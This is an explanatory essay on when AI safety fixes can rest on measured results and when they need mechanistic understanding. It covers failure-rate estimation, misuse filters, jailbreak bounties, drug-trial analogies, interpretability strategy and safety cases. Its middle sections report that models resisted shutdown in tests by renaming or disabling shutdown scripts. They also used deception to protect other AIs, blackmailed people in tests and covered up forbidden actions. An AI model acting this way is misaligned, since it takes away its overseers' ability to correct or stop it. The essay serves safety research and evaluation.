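Angell and colleagues found a way to calculate the conversion factor for a single request. They steered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, drew $k$ answers $x_i$ from the steered model, and estimated the original model's rate of harmful answers as

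$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of the answer under the original and steered models, and $h$ is 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not. A harmful answer that steering made 1,000 times likelier counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 answers, they could estimate rates of around one in 10,000. Nobody has to know why the steering works, because the ratio corrects for it, although badly chosen steering makes the estimate noisy. But the estimate is only for that model and that request.

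In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often rare failures occur across many prompts, without access to a model's internals. They split a rare event into steps. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, and one in ten of those answers is very long, then 1% of prompts produce a very long answer. With more steps, they can estimate much smaller probabilities. But they generate the prompts from random numbers and say the results shouldn't be read as rates in real use.

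### When prediction needs a mechanism

Predicting behavior beyond the tests doesn't always require knowing the mechanism. Jones and colleagues could use hundreds of queries to forecast behavior over tens of thousands because the queries came from the same source, and OpenAI could predict changes between models because people kept using ChatGPT in much the same way. A record of successful forecasts is a reason to trust the next one, as long as conditions stay similar.

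When they don't, the developer needs some other reason to think the pattern will continue. Littlewood and Strigini show that if engineers test a system for 1,000 hours and want to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million, they have to start out more or less believing that it will. That belief could come from a long record with similar systems or from a very simple design, but a new and more capable AI model has neither. Knowing the mechanism could provide the missing reason. If the developer of the chatbot knew that it refuses because it represents a request as dangerous, and that it forms the same representation in every language, clean tests in English would also be evidence about how it behaves in Swahili.

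A developer without such knowledge can still avoid depending on a tiny failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini describe British guidelines for nuclear power stations under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seems. Separate safety mechanisms must provide the rest of the protection. By the rule of three, about 30,000 tests without a failure are enough to support a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000, provided the tests resemble the emergencies in which the software must work.

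## Recognising problems where a working method is enough

Few alignment problems require a failure rate as low as a nuclear power station's. If a chatbot sometimes forgets to close a bracket in the code it writes, its developer can try a fix, count the missing brackets again and keep the fix if there are fewer. The developer doesn't need to know why the fix worked, and would fix very little if they insisted on finding out every time. But such problems are hard to tell apart from ones that look equally simple, such as an agent that sometimes ignores an instruction to stop.

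### Six criteria

It is reasonable to accept a method on its results alone if:

1. The failures are frequent enough to measure.
2. Someone notices them when they happen.
3. Each failure does limited harm, which people can undo.
4. The tests resemble real use.
5. The system has no reason or ability to behave differently when tested.
6. The developer can monitor the fix after release and withdraw it.

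These criteria overlap with the conditions for trial and error, but they are for deciding the narrower question of whether a developer with a good score can stop there instead of looking for an explanation. Two of them, limited harm and the option of withdrawing the fix, reduce the damage if the score is wrong. The other four concern whether the score is right. A developer can accept some doubt about a score if mistakes would do little damage, but not if one mistake could be disastrous.

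"Frequent enough" has a rough numerical meaning. Suppose a developer tests the old and new versions of a chatbot on the same number of requests, and the fix really does halve the failure rate. If the old version fails $m$ times on average, the new one fails $m/2$ times, and the gap between the two counts varies by chance with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{1.5m}$. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the average gap has to be about 2.8 standard deviations:

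$$\frac{m}{2} \ge 2.8\sqrt{1.5m}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m \ge 47$$

The developer needs about 940 requests for each version if the fault affects 5% of replies, and 47 million if it affects one reply in a million.

When a fault is visible, a developer can meet the fifth criterion without understanding why the method works, because they can also count failures in real use. If the fault becomes five times rarer both in the tests and among users, it hardly matters whether the model recognised the tests. Nobody can make that comparison for a fault that users don't notice, so there the criterion does seem to require understanding.

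### Everyday faults

The table applies the criteria to six problems. The answers are judgements about typical cases and could change if the same system were used differently.

| Problem | Frequent and visible | Limited and reversible | Tests resemble use | Same behaviour when tested | Developer can monitor and withdraw the fix | Are results enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | Yes | Usually | Yes | Real use can confirm it | Yes | Yes |
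| Faulty formatting | Yes | Usually | Yes | Real use can confirm it | Yes | Yes |
| One known jailbreak | Yes | Depends what it unlocks | For that jailbreak | Probably | Yes | For that jailbreak |
| Spam that gets past a filter | Partly | Mostly | Until spammers adapt | Yes | Yes | With continued testing |
| Weapons advice that gets past a filter | No | No | Until attackers adapt | Yes | Perhaps too late | No |
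| An agent resisting shutdown in real use | Not reliably | Depends on its powers | Doubtful | Doubtful | Not if it resists that too | No |

Excessive refusals are among the easiest alignment problems, but fixing them can cause a harder one. Training a chatbot to explain how to "kill" a Linux process might also make it more willing to help someone hurt a person. The refusals meet all the criteria, but the new harmful replies may not, so the developer has to measure both. Partly because it had no test for sycophancy, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic.

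A program can usually check formatting. But a misplaced decimal point in a prescription is a formatting fault too, and it could kill someone. How much a failure matters depends on the harm it can do where people use the system, however trivial the fault sounds.

Weaknesses that seem narrow are harder to judge because they may be part of a broader problem. Anthropic's researchers consider it sensible to train directly against one particular jailbreak, but when they trained directly against blackmail, the model's test results improved while the broader misalignment remained. A developer can check for a broader problem by testing related behaviour that the fix didn't target. If one jailbreak stops working but ten variations on it still succeed, the weakness was broader than it seemed.

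### Filters against misuse

A misuse filter is a separate model that reads requests and replies and blocks dangerous ones. In October 2024, Anthropic added plans to the page for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) that described filters as one of four layers of protection, along with controls on who gets access, slower checks on conversations afterwards, and a procedure for finding and patching new jailbreaks. Anthropic intended to keep retraining the filters on attacks found through the other layers. These plans don't require knowing how a filter recognises a dangerous request.

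A filter presumably works the same way in tests as in use. But attackers have a reason to change their methods, so earlier tests may not resemble later attacks, and the results stay relevant only if testing continues.

Anthropic has long run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) explains that the company might one day face attackers more sophisticated than any it could imitate this way. In February 2026, Anthropic set out to build an internal method at least as good as its hundreds of bounty participants combined. According to an October update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), an automated system achieved this for its biological weapons filters. Anthropic compared the system with the best human entry on eight questions for each of three generations of filter. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other.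 It took one or two days, whereas the bounties had taken weeks to months.

Anthropic chose the standard in advance, which makes the result more convincing, although Anthropic also judged the result. But the comparison measures how good the attacks are, not how rarely the filters fail. Stronger attacks are evidence of better testing, but if anything they count against the filters they defeated. Anthropic acknowledges that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

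An occasional failure of the filter is tolerable for spam, because the company can block the account, patch the filter and carry on. With biological weapons, a single failure might cause irreversible harm, so good test results are a reason to use the filter but not to rely on it alone.

### When Gemini resisted shutdown

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave language models maths problems and told them partway through that their machine was about to shut down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown to finish the problems. This looks like a drive to survive, and Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined whether it was one.

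In DeepMind's version, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to run a command to receive each new problem and submit all its answers at the end. On the third use, it received a message that the next use would trigger a shutdown. If it ran the command again, it would follow its instructions but lose its answers. The researchers counted Gemini as complying only if it ran the command on its very next turn, and they ran 1,000 episodes of each variant.

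| What Gemini was dealing with | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No warning beforehand | 7% |
| A warning that a shutdown might come and that it must allow it | 84% |
| A statement that allowing shutdown overrides every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model would replace it after its deletion | 100% |
| The original instructions, with shutdown only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

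The 7% figure can overstate how much Gemini resisted, because responses such as trying to submit early or save its work also counted as failures to comply. With the warning, though, Gemini sometimes tried to rename the shutdown script or remove the script's permission to run.

To find out why, the researchers read the reasoning Gemini wrote before acting. Whenever it failed to comply despite the warning, it wrote that it had to complete its task or at least save its progress. In 89% of these episodes, it also wrote about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. One of the researchers later compared its position to being told in an escape room that taking the key will end the game early.

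This suggested telling the model which instruction took priority, and when the prompt did so, the resistance stopped. The same wording worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, with no resistance in 500 episodes of each variant. If Gemini had been trying to survive, the threat of deletion should have brought some resistance back, but it didn't. The researchers needed only the model's written reasoning and a few changes to the prompt to find a case where the two explanations predicted different results.

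The prompt fix meets most of the criteria in this setting. The failures were common and visible in the logs, a simulated shutdown harms nobody, and anyone can remove the added sentence from the prompt. A developer running this maths task could use the new wording without learning anything more about Gemini.

The results support much less outside it. By the rule of three, 1,000 episodes without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, and 500 with up to 0.6%. The new instructions also made two changes at once. They told Gemini which instruction came first, and they told it to keep running the command, because it had sometimes done nothing in the belief that this was how to accept a shutdown. Part of the rise from 84% to 100% may come from that second change. A model that suspects a puzzle also fails the fifth criterion, because if its resistance wasn't serious, its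 compliance may not have been either.

Other models and wordings gave worse results. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade told models that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction", which reduced resistance without ending it. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter instructions. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on 13 models and found that they were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, even though developers normally put standing rules there. DeepMind's team also tried Palisade's wording in its own environment and found it less effective than the team's wording. The team calls clarified instructions a "sticking plaster"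 and doesn't claim that they work in general.

A commenter on the study argued that ambiguity doesn't explain Gemini's behaviour. In the commenter's view, Gemini inferred that a shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, as it would for almost any goal, and yielded only because current models put even more weight on explicit instructions. Developers can forbid such behaviours one at a time, but the same reasoning will produce others that nobody thought to forbid. One of the researchers replied that a model that takes its goals and limits from the prompt is much less worrying than one with its own goals, and that this experiment is no longer evidence of a model with its own goals. Both could be right. They disagree mainly about whether clear instructions will keep overriding this reasoning as models train on longer tasks, which an experiment with maths problems can't settle.

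### Drugs with no known mechanism

Medicine has far more experience of accepting treatments on their results. US rules for the labels of older drugs, set out in eCFR's *Specific requirements on content and format of labeling*, generally require "adequate and well-controlled studies" for every use listed, but they don't require a mechanism. For newer drugs, the FDA's *Clinical Pharmacology Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2016) tells companies that if they don't know how a drug achieves its effect, "a statement about the lack of this information must be included". They must also avoid speculative claims about untested mechanisms. Alignment researchers have no such rule, and often present a measured success and a guess about its cause as a single finding.

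Lithium is a good example of a treatment that doctors can use without knowing how it works. The current US label from Hikma Pharmaceuticals (2022) dates its approval to 1970, yet a label reproduced by the drug database DrugCentral still states that the "specific biochemical mechanism of lithium action in mania is unknown". Mania is visible and tends to recur, so doctors can tell whether the treatment helps. Lithium also acts the same way inside a clinical trial as outside one, though patients know they are in a trial, which is why trials use placebos. The drug can be toxic at doses close to the ones that work, but the danger depends on its level in the blood, and the label advises doctors to have prompt blood tests available before starting treatment. Doctors can therefore monitor the treatment and stop it if necessary.

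Drug labelling rules do require an explanation of mechanism where trials help least. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), if a drug has a well-understood mechanism that might harm a developing fetus, the label must explain that mechanism. Drug trials have usually left out pregnant women, so the tests don't resemble use in pregnancy, and knowledge of the mechanism has to make up for some of the missing evidence.

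Warnings need less evidence than claims of benefit. For older drugs, companies must add a warning once there is reasonable evidence linking the drug to a serious hazard, even if nobody has proved the drug causes it. Similarly, AI developers could sensibly restrict a system when it shows signs of danger, without waiting to find out why.

### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows what can happen when doctors trust a mechanism and a proxy. People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, which can develop into a fatal rhythm. Doctors reasoned that suppressing the extra beats would save lives, and drugs such as flecainide suppressed them well. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts that the FDA approved flecainide in 1985 for a different, sustained rhythm disorder. Early data had already linked the drug to new rhythm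 problems, especially in people with heart disease, and CAST began in 1987 to test whether suppressing extra beats prevented sudden death.

The trial randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after checking that a drug could suppress their extra beats. Judged by the proxy, the treatment had already worked for all of them. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports that over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients died on flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. That is 8.3% against 3.5%, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The investigators stopped using both drugs in 1989. They continued with a third until 1992, when they stopped it because it also raised mortality.

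Doctors treating individual patients would have struggled to notice the harm. Non-fatal problems, such as fainting and new rhythm disturbances, were about equally common with the drugs and the placebo. When a patient died, the death looked as if it had been caused by the disease the drug was supposed to treat. The harm was irreversible and nearly impossible to detect without a comparison group, so even excellent results in reducing extra heartbeats weren't a good enough reason to use the drugs.

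The doctors already had a plausible mechanism, so waiting for one would not have helped. They relied on a proxy instead of measuring whether patients lived, which was what they cared about. A low rate of harmful replies in a test may be a similar proxy if the developer's real concern is what a model does when it has power and nobody is watching.

In their final report, the investigators couldn't explain the extra deaths, but a strong warning for such patients still followed. Bad results can be generalised too widely, just as good ones can. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, accepts that the warning was justified but argues that doctors went too far by also avoiding flecainide in people with quite different heart conditions, whom CAST had never tested.

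### Whether a causal claim needs a mechanism

Philosophers of medicine disagree about what to learn from such cases. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argue that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally takes evidence of a mechanism as well as statistical evidence that the treatment makes a difference. Statistics alone can mislead if the treated and untreated groups differ in some other way. Jeremy Howick puts much more weight on good comparative trials. The heart drugs are a standard example for his side because a trial overturned a convincing story about a mechanism.

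Bennett Holman disputes the example. According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, he considers the episode a case of massive bias caused by drug companies' money, and concludes that it doesn't give enough reason to prefer statistical evidence over mechanistic evidence. If he is right, the episode may show more about who was paying for the evidence than about which kind is better. AI companies test their own products, so his point is relevant to them whichever side is right.

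For alignment, much of the disagreement disappears once we specify the claim. Howick's view works well for the claim that a method caused an improvement in one model on one kind of input, since comparing the model with a copy trained without the method is enough to test it. For the claim that the method will also work on a more capable model or in a new use, something like Russo and Williamson's demand seems right, because the comparison didn't cover the new case and the developer needs a reason to expect the same result.

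In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London applied a similar argument to medical AI. He pointed out that doctors already make many decisions they can't fully explain. He argued that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, showing that a system's results are accurate can matter more than explaining how it gets them. CAST supports his argument, since checking the results exposed the mistake. But the argument applies only where someone can check the results, as when a biopsy confirms whether a network was right about a mole. No comparable test can confirm whether a model has good values.

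### How a problem stops meeting the criteria

A fault that occurs at the same rate can do more harm once the system is allowed to do more. Suppose a chatbot misunderstands 1% of requests to tidy up a list of files, and people make 10,000 such requests a day. If it only suggests what to delete, about 100 people a day get a bad suggestion, and most of them ignore it. If the developer lets it delete the files itself, those 100 people lose files, and they can't get them back unless somebody kept a backup.

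More capable models may also fail in new ways that an old fix doesn't cover. In 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested whether models would protect other AI systems from shutdown. According to OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026), models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro used deception to protect them without being told to. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI it had a good history with.

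DeepMind's explanation for the maths task doesn't obviously extend to models protecting other models. In Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Dawn Song, one of the researchers, says that the prompts did not stress the importance of completing any task. The same article describes a Google DeepMind study in which models almost stopped scheming or sabotaging things to preserve themselves once such language was removed. DeepMind's researchers added that businesses hardly ever use such language in their prompts. These findings are compatible, because a model might accept its own shutdown and still interfere with another's. But a developer who had added a sentence about the model's own shutdown and assumed the problem was solved would have missed the new behaviour.

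The forum post *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* notes that clear instructions also failed in Anthropic's tests, where explicit safety warnings didn't stop models from blackmailing people. These results show that a fix working in one scenario is weak evidence that it will work in another. They don't show how often deployed models resist shutdown, because these scenarios were also artificial.

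Developers therefore need to recheck the criteria whenever they release a more capable model, give an existing one new permissions or offer it to a different group of users. If a problem no longer meets the criteria, they could try to find the mechanism, but there may be a quicker solution. The developer of the file assistant could keep deleted files for 30 days, or require a person's approval before each deletion. The assistant would still misunderstand just as many requests, and nobody would know why, but its mistakes would again do little harm.

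## Choosing between research on understanding and research on measured tasks

When results aren't enough and nobody can limit the damage from a mistake, someone has to learn more about how the system works. A researcher or funder can try to explain neural networks in general, without knowing when the explanation will be useful, or pick a safety task that people can measure now, such as discovering a model's hidden goal, and pursue whatever improves the result. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved towards the second option.

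### Google DeepMind's case for proxy tasks

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, explains why Google DeepMind's team turned away from its earlier hope of reverse-engineering networks almost completely. Models had become capable enough to show behaviour worth studying, such as evaluation awareness, while progress on reverse-engineering had been disappointing. One obstacle is self-repair. When researchers switch off part of a network, other parts may compensate, so the experiment understates what the disabled part normally does. The team suspects that networks have some understandable structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that researchers have hardly begun to explain.

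Under the new approach, a project starts from a "North Star", a goal that would help people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI doesn't exist yet, so the researchers choose a proxy task on a current model. If the goal is to stop future models behaving differently when tested, the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a model that already shows it. Success on a good proxy task would make the researchers think they had come closer to the goal. Lower reconstruction error in SAEs didn't meet this standard.

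One project began with the problem that training data can contain a misleading cue that nobody can remove, such as signs that the model is in training. The researchers built datasets in which every example had an unwanted cue, then tried to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. Several ideas failed, but blocking the directions in the model's internal activity that corresponded to the cue during fine-tuning worked. This method could also prevent emergent misalignment.

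Google DeepMind also allows research driven by curiosity, but with a time limit, ideally two weeks. After that, researchers should find a task that confirms their insight or move on. They should also try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought, or steering. Simple methods were enough to explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown. The first example in Neel Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* is Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the best direction came from a single pair of texts, despite the effort the field had put into SAEs.

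DeepMind argues that a measured task can test a prediction that follows from an explanation. This is its response to the worry that measured tasks reward results and ignore understanding. For example, if a single direction in a model's activity controls refusal, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests, and it does.

In a similar project, researchers compared a reasoning model with its base model and found that their predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model goes back over its work. The base model could also backtrack reasonably well once it had written "Wait", which suggested that the training had largely taught the model *when* to backtrack. To test this, the researchers had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. The combination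 recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

This is close to the most demanding test of an explanation, predicting a new result. But DeepMind also lets researchers choose the task after they have the insight, which makes success easier because they already know what their finding is likely to be useful for.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of the "tantalizing possibility" of understanding AI systems' inner workings before they became overwhelmingly powerful. He compared the goal to a highly precise MRI scan of a model.

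*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a more modest plan. The team had mainly worked on a long-term programme to break models into interpretable components and describe how those components interact. It now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult and partial answers are needed more urgently.

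Research on understanding is urgent partly because models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. After such an incident, investigators need to find out what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation influenced it, then explain this to the public. Some of the monitors Anthropic already uses are based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

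The team still does basic research on how models think and generalise. It also wants to predict how training will affect alignment, which is hard without some idea of the mechanism. So Anthropic is still looking for explanations, though a complete list of a model's parts is no longer its main goal.

Lindsey also relies less on tasks than DeepMind recommends. According to DeepMind, he finds them useful for confirming a result but not for guiding the research. Researchers steered Sonnet 4.5 because they were curious what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. A team trying to uncover as much misbehaviour as possible could have ended up with a direction that simply made the model behave badly.

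### How tasks can displace understanding

In a comment on DeepMind's post, the researcher Richard Ngo argues that choosing research by asking how it will have an impact, and whether it will do so within ten years, steers people away from important science. Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them.

Ngo later distinguishes engineering approaches from scientific ones, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He says that if a scientific approach worked, people would know in advance. This is the most important part of his objection, because when a failure would be irreversible, developers need to know in advance that a method works. The argument from Newton and Darwin is weaker. We remember the curious people who made great discoveries, so their example doesn't show how often curiosity leads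 nowhere.

Rohin Shah, also at Google DeepMind, replied that nearly all progress in the world comes from incremental work. He thinks methods such as monitoring a model's chain of thought could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure of that beforehand. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had driven much of the AI progress that now worries people. DeepMind's team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to pursue it. But it thinks researchers already do too much of this work because they enjoy it.

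In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that studying a model's internals is slow and expensive, yet the results have to compete with simple methods that ignore the internals. If only better scores count as progress, only research that raises scores will survive. Yogesh says tools that turn a model's internal activity into text may fail on both understanding and measured performance, since nobody can trace which part of the activity produced a description, and the description may be false.

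DeepMind's prediction tasks answer this only if funders value a correct prediction as much as a higher score. A single score could miss important findings. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A funder looking only at that score might have ended the project. But the neurons also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested, which are supposed to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, appear to hide it instead. Developers who rely on unlearning need to know this, and they could not have learned it from a detection score.

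Even a well-chosen task can stop representing the goal as models change. Suppose a lie detector catches every lie that a model admits to in its written reasoning, and no others. On a benchmark where models admit to 95% of their lies, it scores 95%. If the next model admits to only 20%, the detector will miss 80% of that model's lies, but its score on the old benchmark will still be 95%. This is a realistic danger as models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning.

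DeepMind uses a similar example and advises researchers to keep looking for ways their proxy could fail, but doesn't give a rule for recognising when it has failed. A second measure can help, as separate audits did when Anthropic trained against blackmail, but it could miss the problem if both measures depend on behaviour found only in present models.

### The case against mechanistic explanations

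Some critics doubt that the older programme was ever a good idea. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that AI models are complex systems, like the weather, and that people seldom understand such systems by starting from their smallest parts, just as meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the air.

They also see a conflict between detail and brevity. A modern model's weights fill terabytes, but an explanation a person can keep in mind may be only a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model could probably be far smaller. A short explanation has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

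People who favor research on measured tasks also point to the record of research on understanding. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a network's decision, but a 2020 study found that some maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that the Chinchilla model used for one task, and these components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

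Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons and adjusting them directly, an approach called representation engineering. Researchers have used it to make models more honest and more resistant to attacks. On this view, developers can make models much safer without knowing in detail how they work.

The argument about brevity is convincing against a short explanation of a whole model, but less convincing against an explanation of one behaviour, which may need only a few of the model's parts. The argument also applies to representation engineering, because a direction averaged over many examples leaves out unusual cases. Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5 with a similar method and could not rule out that the direction also carried information about ethics. Knowing more about the mechanism could have settled whether it did.

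Hendrycks and Hiscott go too far in calling the returns "roughly nonexistent". Stanford's Chris Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, lists several discoveries about networks' internals that led to better systems. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus built a record-setting image classifier using a new method for tracing such classifiers' decisions. But most of Potts's examples improved what systems can do, so they don't show that the research makes systems safer.

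### Bets on a deeper understanding

Four days after DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI, speaking only for himself, defended the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares today's practical methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works. A developer who doesn't know why the fix worked can't tell when it will stop working. Gao expects AGI to look very different from current models, so he wants knowledge that will still apply to it.

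He also argues that progress in ambitious research can be measured. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model completes sentences like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango. Their explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

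However, the team achieved this by training new models designed to have few connections. The result shows that researchers can build networks that are easier to explain, but not that they can explain the ones people already use. Gao guesses that the technique will extend to existing models. He also says that every current method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of understanding. He sees this as room for improvement, though a funder could equally see it as a sign that much work remains. If Cammarata of Goodfire is right that most neurons already have a clear meaning, there may be less left to do.

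A commenter on Gao's post doubts that the ambitious programme can reach its goal. To answer even one question about a model with certainty, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in it that might change the answer. The commenter also asks how the ambitious programme differs from the pragmatic one if a good approximate answer is enough. Another commenter replies that the practical methods are limited. When developers use an internal warning sign to correct a model, the correction also favours changes that hide the sign. With a deeper understanding, developers might be able to correct the cause instead.

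Other researchers study how training produces a network's structure. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) sets out a programme for explaining how training data shape what happens inside a model and how it generalises. It draws on singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades. In a simplified form, the theory compares groups of similar solutions by

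$$F(n) \approx nL + \lambda \ln n$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $L$ is the average loss of the best solutions in the group, and $\lambda$ measures their effective complexity. The group with the lowest $F$ is the most probable. When there are few examples, a simple solution can be more probable even if it is less accurate, but accuracy matters more as the number of examples grows.

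Suppose our chatbot could learn when to refuse either by reacting to certain words, with a loss of 0.10 and a complexity of 10, or by judging the user's intent, with a loss of 0.09 and a complexity of 100. Reacting to words has the lower $F$ until there are about 104,000 examples, after which judging intent does. If someone could calculate these figures for a real chatbot, they could predict how much data it needs before it stops refusing to "kill" a Linux process.

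These figures are invented, and applying the theory to real models is difficult. Most of the theory's results concern Bayesian inference, which tracks how probable each possible set of weights becomes as more data comes in. Ordinary training doesn't necessarily find the most probable weights. *You Are What You Eat* nevertheless cites experiments in which the theory was a useful guide to how structure develops inside networks. A successful theory of this kind could help researchers predict the effects of a training run before it starts, which is hard to do by studying one finished model.

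### What the choice depends on

Much of the dispute comes down to three questions about the world.

| Question | Answer that favours measured tasks | Answer that favours deeper understanding |
|---|---|---|
| How much time is there? | Dangerous systems may arrive within a few years | There is a decade or more, or AI can greatly speed up the research |
| Can researchers explain large networks in depth? | Partial explanations are the most we can expect | Methods that work on small networks will lead to ones for large networks |
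| Will future systems resemble present ones? | Closely enough for today's methods to carry over | No, so methods that fit today's models will fail |

A rough calculation shows how the answers interact. Suppose a task-focused project has a 40% chance of producing a useful tool, and the tool has a probability $r$ of still working on the systems that matter. A project on deeper understanding has a 5% chance of succeeding, would be worth ten times as much, and has a probability $t$ of finishing in time. Their expected values are

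$$0.4r \quad\text{and}\quad 0.05 \times 10 \times t = 0.5t$$

If $r$ is 0.7 and $t$ is 0.3, the task-focused project is better, by 0.28 to 0.15. If future systems are so different that $r$ is only 0.2, the project on understanding is better, by 0.15 to 0.08. But if the project on understanding has a 1% chance of success instead of 5%, its value falls to 0.03, and the task-focused project is better at either value of $r$. This assumes, generously, that a deep understanding of present systems would apply fully to future ones. DeepMind doubts this, and says that much existing interpretability work doesn't transfer well.

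Google DeepMind especially values research that produces useful results within two to five years, because it takes seriously the possibility that AGI will arrive in that time. But it would recommend frequent feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because it thinks feedback helps researchers make faster progress. Gao also wants feedback, and disagrees mainly about whether measures of understanding can provide it.

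Future systems may not resemble present ones, and there is already some evidence against relying too heavily on the simplest methods. Reading the chain of thought worked well for Gemini's shutdown resistance in 2025, but by the end of 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were reporting models whose written reasoning reveals less. DeepMind's advice to try simple methods first is still sensible, but researchers can't assume that the same methods will keep working.

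A field can also support both kinds of research, and the tenth team working on a task usually adds less than the first. DeepMind wants ambitious reverse-engineering to be one approach among several, and Hendrycks and Hiscott would reduce mechanistic research without ending it. A developer who must decide about a release next month needs results on measured tasks. A funder who can wait ten years has more reason to support deeper understanding, particularly now that two leading companies have turned towards work that produces results sooner.

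That funder can find out in less than ten years whether the money is doing any good. They could ask a team working on singular learning theory to predict how many examples a small model will need before its refusals depend on intent instead of particular words. The team would write down its prediction, train the model and check whether the prediction was more accurate than a simple forecast made without the theory.

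## Saying in a safety report why a system is believed safe

A developer with a release date has to decide whether a model is safe enough before anyone has a theory of how networks learn, and the leading companies increasingly publish the reasons for their decisions. Two people can agree that a model is safe but disagree about why, and they should then expect different things from the next model.

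METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, disagreed with Anthropic about why the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but it attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to their alignment training or Anthropic's safeguards.

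### Inability and disposition

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides a large claim, such as "our staff can let this model write code without serious risk of sabotage", into smaller ones that people can check. The stated use matters because a model that is safe when engineers review its code may not be safe when it runs a power grid.

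A developer can argue that a model is safe because it couldn't cause the harm even if it tried (inability), because it wouldn't try (disposition), or because safeguards would stop it. In a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) stated how much reassurance each kind of evidence gave about each route to catastrophe. Anthropic found its evidence more reassuring about harms that take long, reliable, undetected work than about harms that a single action could cause.

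A simple calculation shows why task length matters. Suppose a model attempts sabotage at a fraction $a$ of its opportunities, and that sabotage takes 20 steps, each of which the model completes undetected with probability $r$. If the steps are independent, the chance of successful sabotage at each opportunity is $a\,r^{20}$.

| Reliability per step | Model that always tries | Model that tries once in 1,000 opportunities |
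|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% | 0.00008% |
| 90% | 12% | 0.012% |
| 99% | 82% | 0.08% |

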